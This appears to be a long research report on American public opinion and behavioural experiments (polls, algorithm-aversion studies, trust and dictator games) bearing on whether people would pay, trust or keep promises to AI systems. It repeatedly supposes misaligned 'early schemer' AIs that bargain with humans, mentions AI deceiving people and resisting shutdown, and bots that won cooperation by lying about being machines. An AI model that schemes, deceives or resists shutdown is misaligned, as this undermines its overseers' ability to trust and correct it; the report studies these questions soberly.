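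These numbers are invented, and few voters reason this way. But they show that the effect of fear depends on whether a halt seems possible and how much would be lost by halting. The polls suggest that many Americans see a halt, or at least a long delay, as a reasonable option. The usual objection is that China would overtake the United States, but only 25% in Verasight's survey were very concerned about that. Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China, so the objection may matter more to them.

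Knowing more about AI may make people more opposed to developing advanced systems. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that majorities saw AI's risks as good reasons not to develop expert-level or superhuman systems. People who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were more likely to say so, but this is a correlation, so teaching people about AI might not change their minds. Just under half of all respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to resist shutdown. A campaign for deals with AI systems would have to explain that AI can deceive people, and voters who have just learned this may well doubt that it would keep its side of a bargain.

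If people came to believe that nobody could stop AI, a deal might look better to them. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how the public understands social issues, already finds signs of that belief. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, an article in The Contrarian by a member of the institute's team, argues that two common ways of thinking about AI, as utopian progress or as an unavoidable apocalypse, both make the future seem fixed. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job, said of AI in an interview with the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

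Being resigned to AI's rise is different from being willing to make concessions, because someone who agrees to pay an AI must think the payment would change something, and a resigned person may think nothing would. Resignation might still be enough for a deal to survive. Someone who sees AI's rise as inevitable could tolerate a payment to an AI that they dislike, without trying to reverse it. That tolerance would be fragile, because people would lose their reason for leaving the money alone if a politician persuaded them that they could take it back.

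Fear of AI could raise support for some kinds of deal with AI systems and lower it for others. The payments that Redwood Research proposes for early schemers would buy proof of misalignment, which would help people regain control. A frightened voter who wants a halt could support such a payment because the proof would be a strong argument for halting. A promise of a large share of the future would look more like an admission that control had failed. No poll has compared support for the two.

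### Distrust of the people who would make the deal

Anyone who negotiated with an AI would also have to persuade the public that the terms were honest, and AI companies are badly placed to do that. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of adults said that AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the proposals were meant primarily to benefit the companies and 9% to protect the public.

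People would be just as suspicious of a company that announced a large payment to its own AI. Many would assume that the payment was a tax dodge or a publicity stunt, or that the company still controlled the money. Their opposition would be aimed at the company, and independent trustees might reduce it.

Governments have a modest advantage over AI companies in public opinion. In Verasight's survey, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, 15% preferred the companies and 35% were not sure. But about half of the respondents in the October poll trusted neither party to handle AI. Fox News found voters split over who should oversee the technology, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. If either party made a deal, the other could easily attack it.

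### Moving AI companies' stock to the public

Polls show much more clearly who people want to receive AI's wealth. In June 2026, Verasight asked whether people supported legislation requiring AI companies "to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among the 849 people randomly assigned to read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among the 841 who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont.

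TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) reports the 69% as the view of all 1,690 respondents, but the figure applies only to the first half of the sample. Combining the two halves gives about 67%. The halves differ by five points, which is barely more than chance would explain in two random samples of this size, and weighting makes chance an even more plausible explanation. Naming Sanders seemed to make opinion slightly stronger on both sides. Strong support was 24% with his name and 21% without it, and strong opposition was 15% and 12%, respectively.

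Most of the 69% who supported the proposal did so only "somewhat" (48% of all respondents). Verasight gave no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to take a side. The question included no objections. TNW lists several, including that the law would seize private property, discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. Answers in the AI Policy Institute's results shifted considerably when the choice changed, and support for the stock transfer might fall a good deal if respondents heard these arguments.

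Some in the AI industry back milder versions of the idea. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme, associated with Donald Trump and OpenAI, under which companies would donate a small stake to the federal government. Some industry sources put the stake at 1% to 5%. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) recounts a 2021 essay in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that large companies contribute shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund that would give every adult cash and stock. At that rate, the public would need at least twenty years to acquire the 50% stake that Sanders wants immediately.

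All these proposals would move wealth from companies and their shareholders to people. A negotiated transfer would move some of it to an AI, but no version of the stock question mentioned that possibility. Someone who supports taxing AI companies may therefore have no objection to paying an AI, but the 69% is not evidence that Americans would share AI's wealth with the machines that help to produce it.

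The two claims could still compete for the same money. Finnveden's example of a large commitment was a company that pledges 10% of its equity to AI payments. Suppose the public owned half of that company, and the company issued new shares to make the pledge. Every existing owner's stake would shrink by a tenth, so the public's would fall from 50% to 45%. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the public would give up $50 billion.

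Today private shareholders would pay for such a pledge, but with a public fund every citizen would pay. Politicians could easily campaign against the pledge by calling it a cut in everyone's dividend. But the fund's managers would have to defend the payment openly, and if they succeeded, a later government might find it harder to dismiss the deal as a private arrangement between a company and its product.

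## Studies of when people hand decisions to machines

Americans tell pollsters that people should keep control of AI. Experiments can test whether they act that way when a machine's decisions would earn them more money than their own. Many participants hand the decision over, particularly if they can still correct the machine a little, but others decide for themselves and lose money as a result.

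### What people say they would hand over

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll that surveyed a probability sample of 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026. Interviewers asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on an AI and a human together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone.

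Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes the result to a lack of trust in AI. But an AI and a radiologist who make different mistakes can catch some of each other's, so wanting both is sensible even if the AI is better. Only the 14% who wanted a human alone clearly gave up accuracy. The question also didn't specify whose reading would count if the two disagreed, and some of the 81% who wanted both might let the AI decide.

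People are much less willing to let an AI direct them. In the same poll, 80% would not take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, and 15% would. Among young adults born in 1997 or later, 69% opposed the military use of AI to select targets and 24% supported it. This is another reason to be cautious about the Heartland poll's result on AI control of the largest militaries.

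Answers vary a good deal by task. In the first week of April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,082 adult citizens from its opt-in panel what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do. Each person saw ten of the fifteen items, so the margin of error for each item is somewhat above the poll's overall 3.9 points.

| Task | Should be allowed | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Offer advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% |
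| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% |
| Provide medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 27% | 54% |
| Provide definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% |
| Recommend how people should vote | 8% | 73% |

Trust is also low when a decision involves ethics. In a poll of 1,099 people a few days earlier, YouGov (2026) found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. For unbiased decisions, the figures were 32% and 56%.

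The Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026 asked about decisions with serious consequences for someone. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. More would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% accepting it for hiring and 26% for parole. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all, depending on the decision.

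Some people seem to think AI could make good decisions unsupervised but would still not let it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults online for the University of Wisconsin-Madison in October 2025. About 22% agreed that generative AI, which produces text and images, can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 53% disagreed. That 22% is at least twice the share in the Rutgers survey who would let AI make the final decision. The comparison is loose because the Wisconsin statement did not specify a decision, so a person could agree with it while thinking of something minor, such as correcting spelling.

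### Losing confidence after a mistake

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm performs better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and tested one possible cause, that people lose confidence more quickly in a machine than in a person after seeing a mistake.

In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business-school admissions officer. They had to forecast how well real students had done compared with their classmates, using test scores, interview ratings and other details from the students' applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. The experiment had three steps:

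1. The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, along with the true results. Another made its own 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were. A third did both, and the fourth skipped this step.
2. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students. They could not mix the two or change their minds later.
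3. They forecast the results of those ten students and earned $1 each time the forecasts they had chosen came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing it perform lowered their average confidence in it from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own worse forecasts did not significantly affect their confidence in themselves.

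Four of the five studies compared people who had seen both sets of forecasts with people who had not seen the model's forecasts. The published test statistics allow a rough calculation of the effect as a correlation, and by convention 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. In the last column, the first group includes only participants who saw the model beat the human.

| Study | Choice | Effect of seeing both | Effect if the model won |
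|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model or own forecasts of student success | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3a | Model or own forecasts of airline passenger numbers | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3b | The same, with 1,036 people | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Model or another person's forecasts of student success | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The effect was always in the same direction, but it was small in the airline studies, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. The effect was not statistically significant among those in Study 3a who saw the model do better. Algorithm aversion is therefore real but may be weak when the machine is far more accurate.

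It also isn't a general dislike of machines, since most participants who had no information about the model's performance chose to rely on it. Later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people may take a risk on a less reliable method because it offers a chance of exceptional accuracy. Someone who hopes for a perfect forecast may prefer a person who is sometimes exactly right to a model that is always slightly wrong.

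The finding about mistakes is discouraging for negotiated transfers. If an AI took a payment and failed to deliver, people might give up on such deals faster than they would on human contractors after the same failure. This is only an inference, since a broken promise, unlike a bad forecast, may be deliberate.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments in which people received advice and could decide how far to follow it. They measured this with the "weight of advice", normally calculated as

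weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Laypeople gave more weight to the same kind of advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person, even though they did not know how the algorithm worked. They gave too little weight to advice in general. Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first guess toward the advice. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. If a woman guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears advice that it holds 160, and changes her guess to 130, her weight of advice is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5.

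The two findings are compatible. Following advice halfway is a smaller commitment than letting a model determine a whole bonus, and participants in the first set of experiments also favoured the model until they saw it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues note that people already rely on algorithms to find films, partners and routes. Yet companies that sell algorithmic advice often present it as human, presumably because they think customers prefer it.

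Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that people's willingness to hand a decision to a machine depends heavily on the task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 paper in *Psychological Bulletin* co-written by Jackson Lu of MIT, covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Coders rated how capable people think AI is in each situation and how much the task needs an answer fitted to the individual. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu explains that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the task does not seem to need personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

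The effects below come from one of the paper's robustness checks, which split the situations at the median rating on each scale. Each effect is the difference between attitudes to AI and attitudes to humans, divided by the spread of the answers. A positive effect means that attitudes to AI were more favourable.

| Perceived AI capability | Need for personal treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 |
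| High | High | −0.36 |
| Low | High | −0.40 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 |

Even in the favourable category, the preference for AI is small and varies between studies. The paper estimates that 80% of comparable new studies would find an effect between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find that people prefer a human.

People are averse to machines making moral decisions, which is both the title and the main finding of Bigman and Gray (2018), one of the papers in the meta-analysis. Doubts about AI's moral competence probably contribute. In the Wisconsin survey, only 20% agreed that generative AI can distinguish right from wrong, while 56% disagreed. High stakes may add to the reluctance. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* cites earlier research in which ethical concerns made people more averse to automated advice on high-risk decisions.

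Aversion has also weakened over time. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people over two decades. The average effect was −0.21. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person judging an AI would give a higher rating than a random person judging a human about 44% of the time (50% would mean no preference). Reactions were most negative to robots, and more negative in transport and public safety than in business. In the most recent years the average effect was close to zero, particularly for judgments of performance and competence.

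Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so older laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much people would resist AI in daily life. The fall in aversion in these experiments does not contradict the polls in which most Americans say AI is developing too fast, because people can become more confident in AI's competence and more afraid of its power at the same time.

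### A little control goes a long way

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to forecast real high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test. Participants knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could rely entirely on their own forecasts or use the model's, and the researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts.

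| Study | Permitted changes | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| Laboratory | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

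The online result is surprising because a change of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. People with a limit of 2 didn't even use all of it, and changed the forecasts by 1.33 on average. With about 200 people in each online group, the study could have missed a difference of several points between the limits, but most of the benefit clearly came from having any control.

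The people who could make changes also earned more, because more of them used the model. In a third study, all participants had to use the model for the first round, but only some could adjust it. Those who could were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was better than they were and to choose an algorithm for the next round. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar preference for adjusting another person's forecasts, so the wish for some control isn't specific to machines.

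A deal with an AI could give people a limited power of this kind, for example by letting trustees hold the AI's money and veto a small share of its purchases. If people respond as they did in these experiments, the veto could make the deal much easier to tolerate while barely restricting the AI. But as far as participants knew, the forecasting model was designed to be accurate. If an AI could spend 98% of its money on something harmful, a veto over the other 2% would do little to reassure people.

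### What people do, and what they let AI do with money

In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about and 20% for medical advice, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. These answers may be consistent, since 49% said they could trust AI some of the time, and people often consult sources they know are sometimes wrong. Chetan Jaiswal, another computer scientist at the university, called the gap between use and trust a striking contradiction.

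The same pattern appears in decisions with more at stake. Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults in late May 2026 for Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Kyle Dropp, the polling firm's president, said people were using AI for health, money and legal decisions although "trust hasn't caught up to usage". In YouGov's April survey, 30% had asked AI for health advice, slightly more than the 27% who thought AI tools should be allowed to give medical information. These may be mostly the same people, so the figures don't prove that anyone used AI in a way they thought shouldn't be allowed. Using AI also isn't always voluntary, since 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job required it.

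People who ask AI for advice still make the decision themselves, whereas an AI agent carries out tasks such as booking a flight or sending an email. Researchers have begun to distinguish between the two. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, examines acceptance of AI both as a tool and as an agent that can make some decisions on its own.

How people use AI to write roughly indicates how much independence they allow it. Among YouGov respondents who use AI to write, 22% had used it to write entire documents or messages that they edited and sent, and 14% had used it for entire ones that they sent without editing (respondents could choose both answers). Some of the 14% may have done so only once, for a message that hardly mattered.

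People may doubt their own ability with money more than the machine's. Thirty-five percent of YouGov's respondents thought they would do worse than an AI chatbot at picking stocks, 16% thought they would do better, and 36% were not sure. Investment advice was also the only one of the fifteen items that more people would allow than forbid. But letting an agent trade is a much bigger step than taking its advice, because an investor can ignore a bad tip but might not notice an agent's bad trades until the money was gone.

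In the forecasting experiments, people could let a model determine a bonus paid in real money, but the amounts were tiny, at most $10 in the 2015 studies and 50 cents in the online study of adjustments. These experiments don't show how people would treat an agent with a credit card. A better measure would be the spending limits users set for their agents, and whether they raise them after a few months without trouble or cut them after one bad purchase. Raising a limit from $50 to $500 would show more trust than any of these polls can record.

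A user who gave an AI a card with a high spending limit could still take that authority back by cancelling the card. The high limit would show that she trusts AI to carry out her instructions, but not that she would let an AI keep $500 and spend it on its own projects.

### Competence is different from motive

Almost all this research measures whether people trust a machine to do a human's job well. In a forecasting experiment, the participant only has to judge whether the model is accurate, because the model gains nothing from the bonus or from misleading anyone. A person bargaining with a misaligned AI has to judge what its goals are, whether it will keep the agreement and what it will do with the payment.

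The meta-analysis found that people prefer AI to humans when they consider it more capable. But in a negotiation with an AI, the same belief could make people more reluctant to deal with it, because a more capable AI could do more with whatever it received and would be harder to catch cheating.

Many people may not think of AI as having motives. In the Wisconsin survey, 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. A person who believes this has no obvious reason to pay an AI for its cooperation. Yet 65% in the same survey agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. At least 7% must have agreed with both statements, so some respondents may have given little thought to what kind of thing an AI is.

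Participants in the forecasting experiments also gave up very little, since they committed themselves for only ten or twenty forecasts. A grant of property would have no such end date. The experiments on adjustment suggest that people will accept a binding commitment if they keep a little control over the result, but the experiments don't test a commitment to a party with goals of its own.

Researchers could test this by changing the forecasting experiment slightly. They would tell some participants that the model's only aim was accuracy, and others that it also earned something for itself whenever they relied on it. Only half of each group would have the right to withdraw after any forecast. If that right mattered far more when the model had its own interests, the usual results on algorithm aversion would be a poor guide to deals with AI. Games played for money against machines are closer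 to such deals because both sides have something to gain.

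## Experiments on sharing money and keeping bargains with machines

Economic games are experiments in which players' choices decide how much real money they and a partner receive. Treating a machine generously usually leaves a player with less, so the games record what people do when cooperation has a price. Four games are especially common:

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a partner who has no say.
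- In the ultimatum game, the partner can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything.
- In the trust game, an opener decides whether to rely on a responder, who can then share the gains or keep them.
- The prisoner's dilemma is the game that Salib and Goldstein use to model conflict with AI, with "defecting" in place of attacking.

The trust game most closely resembles a deal with an early schemer. The AI would move first by proving that it is misaligned, and people would then decide whether to pay. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used the payoffs below, with each point worth 2 cents.

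| What happens | Opener's points | Responder's points |
|---|---|---|
| The opener ends the game at once | 30 | 30 |
| The opener cooperates and the responder shares | 70 | 70 |
| The opener cooperates and the responder keeps the gains | 0 | 100 |

A responder who betrays the opener gains 30 points, or 60 cents. If p is the chance that the responder shares, an opener who cooperates can expect 70p points, while one who ends the game is sure of 30. Cooperating therefore earns more on average only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

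### Exploiting a cooperative AI

Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other. Karpus and colleagues tested two explanations. People might protect themselves because they expect a machine to be selfish, or they might take advantage of a machine because they expect it to cooperate. In nine experiments, 1,975 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each played one game once, against either a human or an AI. The researchers programmed the AI to cooperate about as often as human players had in the same role.

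Besides the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used three other games. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the stag hunt, a player cannot earn more by defecting against a partner who cooperates. In the reciprocity game, which the researchers designed, the partner takes a risk for the participant with no prospect of gain. The participant then chooses between $1 each and $2 for herself alone.

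| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, as opener | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, as responder | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

The biggest gap was among responders in the trust game, where 55 of 73 (75%) shared with a human and 26 of 77 (34%) shared with an AI. Chance could plausibly shift a gap between groups of this size by about 15 points, far less than the 41 observed. Mistrust can't explain the gap, because responders already knew that their partner had cooperated. Beforehand, 83% had predicted that the AI would cooperate, and 79% had predicted that a human would.

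People cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with a human when betrayal would gain them nothing. In the stag hunt, a participant could have finished ahead of a cooperative AI by accepting 50 points instead of 100, but few did, apparently because they wanted the money more than they wanted to beat a machine.

An AI opener that cared about points would do better to end the game than to cooperate with these Americans. Ending the game would bring it 30 points, while cooperating would bring 24 on average. A human opener who cooperated could expect about 53. The game is an imperfect comparison with a real deal, because responders had promised nothing, so keeping the 100 points was ungenerous but broke no agreement.

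The result also differs between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 of the earlier American participants. In the trust game, 56% of Japanese responders shared with an AI and 66% with a human. Cooperating would therefore earn an AI opener in Japan an expected 39 points, enough to make the risk worth taking.

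Japanese participants also felt guiltier than Americans about exploiting an AI, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans who exploited a human rated their guilt at only 1.5, so the low American rating for AI may be partly because small betrayals in an anonymous game don't trouble people much.

Karpus and colleagues' data show that the exploitation of AI was weaker in Japan than in the United States, but not that it was absent, as they describe it. When Japanese participants could exploit a partner they knew or expected to cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The contrast between the two countries is clearer in the trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

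### Who gets the machine's money

Selfishness towards a machine is hard to interpret because a machine usually has no use for money. Many people who would keep a promise to another person might see no reason to give up 60 cents if nobody receives it. In the comparison between Japan and the United States, the AI's points benefited nobody.

Karpus and colleagues, citing a 2021 review by March of experiments with computer players, report that people consistently behave more selfishly towards artificial agents. But most experiments of this kind don't tell participants what happens to the machine's earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) checked the instructions of 160 experiments and found no such information in 132 of them.

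They then ran an experiment with 1,198 Americans from Prolific to find out how much this matters. The 899 who made decisions each chose 30 times between two divisions of money, one better for the decider and one better for the partner, and the researchers paid out one of the 30 at random. Some deciders were dictators, and others responded to a partner who had first chosen whether to let them decide. The table combines the results of both games with the number of earlier experiments that used each arrangement.

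| Partner, and who received the partner's money | Earlier experiments | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| A human, who kept it | – | 29.9% |
| A machine; another participant received it | 7 | 24.3% |
| A machine; its programmer received it | 2 | 23.5% |
| A machine; participants heard nothing about the money | 132 | 14.5% |
| A machine; the machine "earned" it | 14 | 13.4% |
| A machine; nobody received it | 5 | 9.4% |

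Much of the apparent meanness towards machines therefore disappears when a person stands to gain. The programmer was one of the experimenters and put the money into the research budget. Even with this rather unsympathetic beneficiary, generosity was ten points higher than towards a machine that kept its earnings. But participants were more generous to a human partner than to a person who received money through a machine.

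von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much people care about a partner who is worse off than they are. In simplified form, their model gives a participant the satisfaction

(1 − β) × own money + β × partner's money

where β is the weight on the partner's money. With β at 0.35 for a human partner, people would give up about 53p to give the partner £1. The figure fell to about 31p when a person received a machine's earnings, and to almost nothing when no human benefited. Participants also stopped returning favours to a machine in that case, which is a bad sign for an AI that helps people first and hopes for payment afterwards.

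People placed almost no weight on a partner's earnings when the partner was better off than they were, whether it was a human or a machine. They might therefore have about as little sympathy for a rich AI that lost a payment as for a rich person who did. This would matter most for the larger offers, under which an AI could own far more than any voter.

People may also adopt beliefs that make it easier to keep the money. Of participants who heard nothing about the machine's earnings, 42% later said that nobody received them. Among 150 people who saw the same instructions but had no money at stake, only 18% said so. Similarly, a voter who wanted to take back money paid to an AI might find it easy to believe that the AI had no real use for it.

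People sometimes exploit an AI even when its earnings go to humans. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and responders in the trust game still exploited it. An institution may be too remote to arouse much sympathy. The result also suggests that the seeming pointlessness of giving money to a machine doesn't fully explain people's selfishness towards AI.

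None of these experiments gave the machine itself a use for the money. Any benefit to the machine depended on the programmer, the other participant or the institution. Even when von Schenk and colleagues told participants that the machine earned the money, the researchers didn't pay it out. People seem to doubt that machines have a use for money. In an earlier survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues cite, average agreement that machines need or want money was 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans. Agreement rose to 65 for the statement that machines act as if they want money when someone programs them to.

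An experiment could let a language model spend its winnings on extra computing time or on a cause of its choice, much as Claude 3 Opus directed a donation in Greenblatt and Fish's test. Participants would need to see how the model had spent earlier winnings to believe that the money mattered to its goals. If they still made generous choices only about 13% of the time, the reason could not be that the machine had no use for money. The existing games provide little evidence about whether people would let an AI keep resources it could use.

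### Promises made to language models

Older machine partners could do little more than choose an option. Language models can negotiate, so researchers can now observe whether people keep their agreements with machines. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 participants play the prisoner's dilemma. Before each choice, the players exchanged two rounds of messages, often agreeing to cooperate. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or a machine and had a new partner in every round of the game.

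The researchers gave the models three characters. A "cooperative" agent tried to help its partner, a "selfish" one cared only about its own score, and a "fair" one balanced both players' interests while slightly favouring its own. People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other humans, and less often with cooperative or selfish agents, but they generally broke promises to agents more often than to humans.

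The cooperative agents always kept their word, yet people broke promises to them more often than to the fair agents, which sometimes cheated. The difference was fairly small (an effect size of 0.24), but it suggests that people won't treat an AI fairly just because it is reliable. Participants may have seen an agent that never retaliated or looked after itself as an easy source of points. The agents also differed in what they wrote, so their record of keeping promises may not explain the difference.

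Participants' expectations of how other people would act predicted their own cooperation better than any other factor measured, including how trustworthy or intelligent the agent seemed. If this holds outside the laboratory, people would be more likely to keep a promise to an AI when they believed that most others intended to keep it. A government or company that broke an early deal with an AI without being criticised could do lasting damage to that belief.

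In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,260 rounds in which 42 students at a Chinese university played with the model GPT-4o. Each student played six rounds with each of five agents, which had different personalities, and could talk with the agent before every decision. In the last four games, students who had said they would cooperate defected 27.6% of the time. They kept their word more often with an agreeable agent (82%) than with an extraverted one (68%).

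Zhang and colleagues report that participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment broke more than half of their agreements with language models, while people in games with other humans break about a quarter of their promises. The students' rate of 27.6% is close to the rate between humans. Meeting the same partner again may have made the students more honest, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to tell. Cooperating was also less risky in the students' game than in a standard prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cooperated with a defector scored no worse than if they had also defected.

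The same study suggests that AI systems may initially trust people's promises too much. Zhang and colleagues asked eight other language models to predict the students' choices. When students in that game announced a move before making it, the models gave them a 69% chance of following through, but the students did so 40% of the time. Given what each student had said and done in earlier rounds, the models lowered their estimate to 40%. The test covers only 53 rounds, but it shows how a history of broken promises could make the next deal harder to reach.

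Language models can be more generous than people in trust games. *Do people trust generative AI, and is it trustworthy?* describes a planned game in which a person can send up to $10 to ChatGPT, which receives three times the amount and decides how much to return. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that language models in trust games returned between 23% and 32%, compared with 17% for humans. If the money triples, the sender needs a third of it back to break even, so neither models nor humans returned enough. The models' generosity also depends on the prompt, and the ChatGPT plan includes an instruction to behave "as a rational person would". Such generosity is weak evidence about how a misaligned AI would treat people.

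### What could protect a promise to an AI

If people exploit cooperative machines without feeling very guilty, a politician who proposed cancelling a payment to an AI might meet little resistance. But a player who betrays a machine gets the money at once, while a voter would have to support a campaign to recover her small share of a public payment. The games therefore show how weak the moral objection to breaking a promise may be, but not how many people would bother to break one.

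Legal enforcement could remove the temptation to break a promise. Redwood proposes holding the money in escrow, which would put it out of the promiser's reach, and a court could order payment. These experiments tested neither arrangement, and players could break any promise without penalty. The closest evidence comes from experiments with 7,917 participants, in which machines themselves punished selfish people. According to PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives*, people earn trust by sharing and by punishing those who don't share, but bots earned less trust. An AI would probably do better to leave enforcement to a human court.

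Researchers have tested repeated dealings more, with mixed results. Salib and Goldstein expect the prospect of future trade to discourage betrayal, and the stag hunt shows that people cooperate with an AI when it is in their own interest. But Scientific American describes an experiment with a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal in which bots got better cooperation by deceiving people about what they were. An AI that signed a contract or owned property could not hide that it was a machine.

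PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports a similar effect of disclosure, with people withholding trust when they knew an AI was involved but behaving normally when they weren't sure. Karpus and colleagues had found that players who moved first trusted an AI as much as a human, and it is unclear why the results differ. Distrust would be a problem before exploitation, because people who distrust an AI may never make a deal with it that they could later break.

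People might be more reluctant to cheat an AI if they believe it can feel. Karpus and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the higher guilt in Japan, where more people think robots have emotions, but they call it speculation. The guilt could also come from concern for reputation or from a habit of imagining a person who benefits from the AI's success. None of these experiments randomly varied whether participants believed the AI had feelings. Wang and colleagues' participants cooperated with the fair agents as often as with humans, even though they rated the agents as less able to feel, so the belief may not be necessary for cooperation.

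Having a human beneficiary is the protection with the best experimental support, because von Schenk and colleagues randomly varied whether there was one and found a clear effect. If an AI asked for its payment to go to medical research, patients and scientists would have a reason to defend the deal. They would have no such reason if it asked for computing power for a project of no value to people.

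## What legislatures, companies and users have done

Legislators, AI companies and users have made decisions about AI with wider effects than the choices of players in an economic game, who risk a dollar or two and affect nobody outside the experiment. Four American states have enacted laws on AI's legal status, and users have campaigned to save a model from retirement. The people involved acted for their own reasons and do not represent the public.

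### Europe's proposal for electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil-law rules for robots. The Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study a special legal status for robots in the long run, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). Under that status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. For the time being, the Parliament wanted humans to remain responsible.

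The Parliament's plan was meant to compensate victims, not to reward robots or buy their cooperation. But a robot that had to pay for damage would need money or insurance, so the plan could still have led to AI systems owning property.

In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter urging the Commission to drop the idea. She rejected the assumption that people could not be liable for what autonomous robots do. She also argued that a status modelled on that of humans might give robots rights, contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights. By 8 June, 257 people in the EU had signed it, including experts in AI, robotics, ethics and law.

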